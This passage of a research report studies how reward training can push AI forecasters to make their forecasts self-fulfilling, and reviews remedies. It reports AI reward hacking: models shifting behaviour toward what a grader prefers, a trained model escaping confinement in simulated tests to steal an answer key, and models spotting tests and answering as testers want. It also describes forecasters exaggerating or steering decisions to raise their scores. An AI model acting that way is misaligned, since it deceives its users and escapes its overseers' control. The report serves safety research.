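| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure is based on about 300 attempts. Across 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities changed little. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second honesty test, where the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

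This matters for forecasting because trainers start with a model that has already been trained. Højmark and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that Mantic trained on resolved questions. Without any extra training, its choices of coding style shifted by 33 percentage points towards whatever it believed the grader preferred. In a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. Choosing one style of loop over another is very different from misleading donors, but the model was already somewhat sensitive to graders before anyone trained it to forecast.

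*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a model that looks for a grade. The team trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its confinement and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model still appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no obvious grader and no misbehaviour to reward, and the team found no sign that it pursued rewards beyond the current task.

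If a forecaster generalised in the same way, it would exaggerate when it expected a program to score the published number, but might be honest in ordinary conversation. It would have no reason to make next month's questions easier. This is only an analogy, because the 80 environments rewarded cheating directly.

Even when all the events are in the past, a model can learn to earn its reward in an unintended way by looking for questions or search results that give away the answers. It is unknown whether this habit would spread to influencing live events, but the possibility gives trainers a reason beyond accuracy to remove such leaks.

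There is also evidence on the other side. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to get Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to cheat on coding tasks. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for tricks. Several of the forecasters described earlier are about this size. A small model trained on carefully filtered past questions therefore seems most likely to learn to forecast truthfully. The outcome is less certain for a large general model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, and the best forecasting systems are built on such models.

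### A test that would decide it

No published experiment appears to have tested a trained language-model forecaster on questions whose outcomes its forecasts could influence, though such a test would not be especially hard to run. The studies of reward-seeking involve code, promises and security tests, and Hudson's study used small networks in an artificial world.

The experimenters would take a model trained only on resolved questions, stop training it, and give it open questions where readers might react to the forecast, such as whether crowdfunding campaigns will reach their targets. For each question, a random draw would decide whether the model is told in the prompt that its forecast will be published or that nobody will see it before the outcome is known. The experimenters would then do what they had told the model. The draw comes before the answer, rather than after it as a counterfactual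 oracle requires. This order lets the experimenters test what the model does with the information.

A model's forecasts could differ between the two groups without any manipulation. In the crowdfunding example, a truthful model that accounts for its effect on readers forecasts a 70% chance of success when its forecast is unread and 80% when it is published, and both forecasts are accurate. A score-maximising model forecasts 70% and 90%, but only 82% of the published campaigns succeed. The experimenters therefore have to compare each group's forecasts with its outcomes. Ordinary overconfidence would affect both groups, while exaggeration to raise the score would add an error of 8 points to the published group alone. Detecting that error at two standard errors would take about 225 campaigns in each group. Detecting an extra error of 2 points would take about 3,600 per group, so a small experiment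 that found nothing would rule out only large effects.

The word "published" might also change the model's tone for reasons unrelated to influencing the outcome, for example by making it more cautious. Testing questions that readers cannot influence, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, would reveal this, because the label should make no difference to those forecasts. Elections in which confidence keeps supporters at home would provide another check. A score-maximising model that could predict how voters would react would understate the favourite's chance in those elections and overstate a popular campaign's chance of success, whereas general overconfidence would push both forecasts the same way.

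The experiment could also randomise whether the prompt says that a program will grade the forecast against the outcome, which could separate a score-maximising model from a reward-seeking one. A score-maximising model, which aims for accuracy for its own sake, would exaggerate published forecasts with or without that statement, while a reward-seeking model would do so mainly when it expected a grade. The grades would have to stay out of training, because otherwise the experiment could teach the behaviour it is meant to detect. Running the same test on the model from before its forecasting training would show whether that training made a difference.

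The greatest difficulty is getting the model to believe the prompt. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training because models often distrust claims about graders in a prompt. In some of their transcripts, the model recognised the set-up as a test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted. Arun similarly argues that promised rewards work only if developers have a record of keeping their word. Experimenters could reduce the problem by hiding the test among a company's ordinary questions and always handling each forecast according to its label.

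The model's written reasoning would offer further clues. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a count in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. If a forecaster wrote about donors' reactions before settling on 90%, its reason for the forecast would be easy to understand. The absence of such reasoning would prove little, since Højmark and colleagues warn that models can act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. The comparison between the two groups would therefore have to be the main evidence.

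## What else weakens the incentive, and at what cost?

Hiding every forecast until its question resolves removes the incentive to make forecasts come true, but customers want to read forecasts in time to use them. Researchers have proposed several remedies that keep forecasts readable and instead change the reward, the question or the forecaster.

### Rewarding the reasoning

A developer can leave the outcome out of the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* does this with DeepForecaster, a 35-billion-parameter model that researches each question on the live web in stages. At the end of each stage, the model writes notes with its current probabilities, its evidence and what to look up next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from its notes.

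A second language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage against a rubric, a fixed list of written criteria. The rubric has 15 criteria, three each for the searches, the evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the notes. Each criterion is worth up to 2 points, and the reward is the total divided by 30, so a stage with 24 points receives 0.8. A stage with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets −1 regardless of its other grades. The judge is never shown the outcome and is instructed not to make its own forecast.

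Making an event happen would not improve the grade, and the developer doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The DeepForecaster team finished reinforcement learning on 680 open questions before those questions resolved.

The protection depends on the judge not counting the forecast's influence on the outcome. The paper proves that if each grade equalled the stage's effect on the expected final reward, training on grades would produce the same average update as training on outcomes, with less noise. In the crowdfunding example, such a grade would include what a published forecast gains by attracting donors, which would restore the incentive to make predictions come true. A real judge is unlikely to calculate that gain, but a rubric protects less as its grades become better predictors of published forecasts' scores.

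UniPat AI's system Echo uses language models to propose criteria for good reasoning, then refines the criteria until their ranking of forecasters matches the forecasters' actual performance as closely as possible (Machine Heart, *Echo*, 2026). Outcomes therefore influence the reward indirectly, even if no single outcome is used to calculate it. According to an article on ohsem.me, the criteria cover "outcome alignment" as well as the structure of the reasoning.

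DeepForecaster's results show that a model can become a better forecaster without outcome rewards. The table gives Brier scores on 126 Polymarket questions and 229 ForecastBench questions.

| Version | Polymarket questions | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Original model, taking notes in stages | 0.193 | Not tested |
| After imitating screened examples | 0.162 | 0.192 |
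| After rubric rewards, with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| After rubric rewards, with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price | 0.134 | Not given |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the rubric rewards, and the last step from 0.162 to 0.147 could be luck because there were so few questions. The gain on ForecastBench is more convincing. However, when the team graded each attempt as a whole instead of in stages, PPO reduced the model's accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 69.8% to 65.1%.

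The drawback of this remedy is that the model earns its reward by satisfying a judge, who may approve of inaccurate forecasts. The team manually checked 150 attempts at 30 questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The paper concludes that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. The result also suggests that the absence of visible reasoning errors doesn't reliably indicate an accurate forecast, at least on these few questions.

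Judges also have biases that a model can exploit. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that rubric rewards encourage longer answers, and that judges small enough to run locally were often too lenient until the team made them list weaknesses first. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rubric that stays the same throughout training is vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepForecaster's average attempt grew from 41,400 tokens to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO, although the judge was instructed not to reward length. The extra text may be useful reasoning, since the forecasts improved too. But exaggerating a probability might lose the model only one or two of its 30 points, and a more impressive discussion of the evidence could make up for that.

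### Scoring rules that limit the error

If the reward has to depend on the outcome, a specially designed scoring rule can reduce the exaggeration on yes/no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a developer knows the steepest slope of *f*, then for any error limit the developer chooses, some strictly proper rule keeps the best-scoring forecast's error below that limit.

The rule follows from the earlier condition for the best announcement. If *g*(*p*) is the slope of the expected score for honesty, then at the best announcement between 0 and 1

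*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *g*(*p*) / *g*′(*p*)

For the Brier score, the fraction equals *p* − ½, so the error grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. If *g*(*p*) is e^(*Kp*) instead, the fraction is 1/*K* for every forecast, so a larger *K* makes the error smaller. The reward is then e^(*Kp*)(1/*K* + 1 − *p*) if the event happens and e^(*Kp*)(1/*K* − *p*) if it does not.

The table applies this rule to the crowdfunding example. The last column compares the penalty for a small error when the true probability is 90% with the penalty for the same error when it is 10%.

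| Rule | Best announcement | Resulting chance | Error | Penalty at 90% relative to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 | The same |
| Exponential, *K* = 5 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.040 | 55 times as large |
| Exponential, *K* = 10 | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.020 | About 3,000 times |
| Exponential, *K* = 20 | 0.8125 | 0.8025 | 0.010 | About 9 million times |

Halving the error squares the imbalance in the last column. At *K* = 20, questions about likely events would dominate every update, and the model would learn almost nothing about unlikely ones. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They also prove that any rule that guarantees such small errors must have stakes that vary exponentially, even if the developer cares only about probabilities between 25%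 and 75%.

The exponential rule also makes the forecaster favour the event happening, because the expected score for an honest forecast rises with *p*. In the bank-run example, a forecaster with a Brier reward is indifferent between the fixed points at 10% and 90%, but one with this exponential reward strongly prefers the run. The developer could reverse the rule by replacing *p* with 1 − *p*, and the forecaster would then prefer to reassure the depositors. But someone would have to decide which outcome is better for each question, and accuracy rewards were appealing because they didn't require that decision.

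For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. The exponential trick works on a yes/no question because the probability can move only up or down, and the rule can become steeper along that one line. With three outcomes, the forecast can move in many directions, and a reward that climbs steeply in one may curve too gently in another to penalise an error there. The trick therefore doesn't work for questions such as which of five candidates will win, or for forecasts of the date on which something will happen.

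### A forecast for each decision

When a forecast affects an event only through somebody's decision, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each option. In the simplified Covid-19 example, policymakers would ask for the chance of an outbreak with social distancing and the chance without it. The answers are 0% and 100%, and both remain correct after the policymakers read them, which no single forecast could do.

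This requires someone to list the possible decisions in advance. It would not help with the crowdfunding campaign, where many donors each decide for themselves. The options also have to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order at each. If the forecast is that the professor won't enjoy the meal, they could order something cheap and then be disappointed, as predicted.

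Conditional forecasts also create an incentive to steer the decision, because the forecaster is scored only on the option the decision-maker chooses. Hudson takes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, in which one option has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker picks the first, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second. The first option is then never tried, so nobody discovers the lie, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875.

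Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker relies on one forecaster and always picks the option that looks best. The decision-maker could instead reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out, but that requires putting a value on every outcome. For an AI system, that means specifying what people want, a difficulty oracles were supposed to avoid.

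Another solution is to make some decisions at random. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder worked this out in 2011 for decision markets, in which traders predict what would happen under each option and the prices guide the choice. Suppose the decision-maker takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10%, and divides the forecaster's loss on the option taken by the probability of taking it. The forecaster's expected loss is then the sum of the expected losses on both options, whichever looks better. Honest forecasts give an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, and understating the first option as 20% raises it to 0.5275. The forecaster can still change the decision, but doing so doesn't reduce its expected loss.

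The random choices lower the decision-maker's own chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. Making them rarer reduces that loss but provides less evidence about the rejected option. If that option is chosen once in a hundred decisions, each of its scores is given a hundred times the weight, which makes training very noisy. Some options should also never be taken, even once. For example, a government could not reasonably commit to ignoring one outbreak in ten to keep its forecaster honest.

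### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's joint scoring avoids most of the need for random decisions by using at least two forecasters. Each makes a forecast for every option, and after the decision its score is

own score − average score of the other forecasters

Under joint scoring, steering the decision towards a more predictable option improves every forecaster's score equally, so the gain cancels out. GRPO's group average has a similar effect within the limits described earlier, but joint scoring also specifies how to use the forecasts. In the simplest version, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best.

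Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both know that the first option has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. If A says 20% for the first option and B is honest, the decision-maker believes B and picks the first. A's Brier loss is 0.09 higher than B's, so A's score is −0.09. If both say 20%, the decision-maker picks the second option and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.09 by telling the truth about the first. If A instead oversells the second option by claiming it has a 60% chance, the decision-maker picks it and A scores −0.1225.

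Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, all options and all forecasters equally, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that such honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident.

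The method can handle long lists of options. The decision-maker can split the list in half, ask about each half, keep the better half and repeat, which reduces 1,000 options to one in about ten comparisons. Alternatively, a forecaster can first predict which option will win, and the decision-maker then compares only that option with all the others as a group.

However, the forecasters have little reason to be accurate about options that nobody takes. One variant gives them a strict incentive by always choosing an option on which they disagree, but the slightest error by either forecaster makes the decision essentially random. A better variant chooses at random only among options the decision-maker would accept anyway.

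The most restrictive assumption is that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose A knows that the second option has a 45% chance, while B believes and reports 25%. If A is honest, the decision-maker picks the first option, on which A and B agree, and A scores zero. If A claims 51% for the second option, the decision-maker picks that one instead. A's forecast is then off by 6 percentage points and B's by 20, so A's expected score is 0.04 − 0.0036 = +0.036. A forecaster can therefore raise its score by steering decisions towards options it knows more about than its rivals do. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future work.

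The proofs also assume that forecasters affect events only through the decision. An agent that could secretly make the chosen option succeed could forecast 100% and beat a rival who didn't know about this ability.

Hudson tested joint scoring in the artificial world described earlier, where small neural networks had learned to steer a simulated decision-maker. One version scored each network against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. The score was always zero, but the network still learned because the program treated the copy's predictions as fixed when adjusting the network. Another version randomly switched off different parts of the network to get two different predictions, then scored them against each other.

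In both versions, the networks became more accurate across all eight options, and the decision-maker's results kept improving, whereas they levelled off without competition. Hudson also applied joint scoring to networks that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for steering, and competing against a different prediction reduced the steering faster and further. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the size of the differences. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of predictions and how the decision-maker combined them. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a language model that forecasts real events.

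### Ignoring the readers

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 work by Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Hudson and Woolverton, suggests ways to keep a forecaster from taking readers' reactions into account. Arun mentions two of them. The first is to ask what would happen in a world without such forecasters. For the crowdfunding campaign, the answer would be 70%, the chance of success with no published forecast.

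Asking the model about a world without forecasters does not by itself change the reward. If the developer publishes the 70% and scores it against the real campaign, which now succeeds 78% of the time, the model loses 0.0064 on average for answering the question correctly. Training would push the model to forecast the real campaign instead, unless the developer also collected outcomes from campaigns without forecasts. Outcomes in a world without forecasters are also becoming harder to estimate, because the evidence a model finds online, including market prices, may already reflect other AI forecasts. The model would have to estimate what those prices would have been without them.

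The second suggestion is to make the model choose as if its decisions could not directly affect what other agents do, as in LCDT, a variant of causal decision theory. When comparing 80% with 90%, an LCDT forecaster would treat the donations as fixed, so it would have no incentive to attract donors and would report the probability it believed.

This would remove the motive even on questions where the forecast has a large influence, without hiding anything. But someone would have to define which parts of the world count as agents. If a trading program buys automatically whenever a forecast rises, a model that doesn't regard the program as an agent could still exploit it. This kind of blindness is also unlikely to arise by default, so it would be hard to produce. Arun writes that both suggestions have problems and would need some modification for a system that forecasts repeatedly.

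### Choosing questions a forecast can't move

A less ambitious remedy is to leave out questions that a forecast could influence. Before live training, a person or a program would check who could change the outcome, whether they might see the forecast and how easily they could act. This check would keep a question about tomorrow's temperature in Dallas but remove one about which words an executive will say on an earnings call.

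Similar-looking questions can differ in whether a forecast can affect the answer. One of DeepForecaster's test questions asked whether a character would say "Leprechaun" in an upcoming episode of the TV series *President Curtis*. If the episode was already finished, no forecast could change the answer, whereas an executive can decide what to say during the call. The filter therefore has to take into account how the event comes about as well as how the question is worded.

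Even an imperfect filter can slow down learning. Suppose one in twenty of FutureWorld's 320 usable daily questions resembled the crowdfunding campaign, and the filter missed a tenth of those, leaving about 1.6 a day. At that rate, it would take 58 years to collect the 34,000 campaigns needed to detect the benefit of announcing 90% instead of 80%. But training can respond to weaker evidence than this, and an agent that can act could gain far more from a single question, so such agents would need a stricter filter.

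The main drawback is that the excluded questions are often the most useful. People want forecasts about elections, bank failures and policy partly because somebody can still influence the outcome. Leaving these questions out of training also doesn't determine how the model will behave when a customer asks them later. A company could have the model refuse to answer them, but its product would then be much less valuable.

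Oesterheld and colleagues mention a looser restriction for models that report fixed points. People could use such a model only on questions that have a single fixed point, and only if that fixed point is desirable. This would allow the crowdfunding question and exclude the bank run. However, the user would need to know roughly how readers react, and the restriction would offer little protection against a model that exaggerates.

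### Predicting one's own next forecast

Distant events pose a separate problem, because training favours questions that resolve soon. Arun's recursive forecasting replaces one long wait for a reward with several short ones. It is meant for models that optimise only for reward received soon after they answer. In the election example described earlier, the August forecast is rewarded for matching September's, September's for matching October's, and October's for matching the result in November.

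In theory, this leads to an honest forecast of the election from the beginning. Suppose the model expects its September forecast to be either 70% or 50%, with equal probability, depending on how a debate goes. Under a squared penalty, its best answer in August is the average, 60%. If the September forecasts are accurate, 60% is also the candidate's chance of winning given what is known in August. The September forecast is also a less noisy target than the election result, with a variance of 0.01 compared with 0.24.

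Arun compares the method to temporal difference learning, an older kind of reinforcement learning that updates an estimate *V* of the current situation *s* from the estimate for the next situation *s*′:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *r* is any reward received between the two estimates, γ is the weight given to the future and α sets the size of the update. In the election example, *r* is zero before the result and γ is 1. If the August estimate is 60%, the September estimate is 70% and α is 0.1, the update raises the August estimate to 61%. Arun's main aim, though, is to get honest answers from a model that already forecasts well, by explaining the rewards to it.

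Errors can build up along the chain. If the model correctly predicts that its next forecast will be a point too optimistic and adds another point, a chain of 24 monthly forecasts could end up 24 points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, because every added point makes the forecast miss its target. But an error that comes only from a lack of knowledge about elections counts once, however long the chain is.

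Recursive forecasting does not remove the incentive to make forecasts come true. Arun warns that any forecasting scheme risks self-fulfilling prophecies, and in this one exaggeration can spread from later forecasts to earlier ones. Suppose the developer applies the method to a crowdfunding campaign and publishes only the last forecast. A score-maximising model announces 90%, and the campaign then has an 82% chance of success. The model's best earlier forecasts are also 90%, because each one has to match the next. The exaggeration improves the last forecast's score, so the model has no incentive to avoid it. Arun's argument that the model won't repeat a mistake it can foresee doesn't apply here, because it assumes the model will later have a reason to avoid the mistake.

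The developer also has to control the final measurement. In Arun's example, the developer asks a model which method will best detect misaligned AI systems, and judges the answer on test systems built for the purpose. The model would score best by recommending the method that works on the test systems, even if that method fails on real ones. Arun also does not recommend using the forecasts as a reward for training another AI, because that AI might learn to tamper with whatever the forecasts measure.

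| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric rewards | The direct reward for an event turning out as forecast | The model learns to satisfy a judge, and accuracy may suffer |
| Exponential scoring rules | Most of the exaggeration on yes/no questions | Extremely uneven stakes, a preference for one outcome, and no such guarantee for three or more outcomes |
| A forecast for each decision | The forecast's influence on the outcome once the decision is fixed | A new incentive to steer the decision |
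| Random decisions | The incentive to steer the decision | Sometimes taking a worse option, and noisy training |
| Joint scoring | The gain from steering towards predictable options | Several equally informed forecasters, and weak incentives for accuracy about rejected options |
| A hypothetical world without forecasters | The readers' reactions, from the question | Answers about a world that customers don't live in, and outcomes that are hard to collect |
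| LCDT | The model's reason to influence other agents | A kind of model that is unlikely to arise by default, and a need to define what counts as an agent |
| Leaving out questions | Most opportunities to learn from influence | Many of the questions that customers care about most |
| Recursive forecasting | The long wait for a reward, but not the incentive to influence events | Errors that can build up or pass back along the chain |
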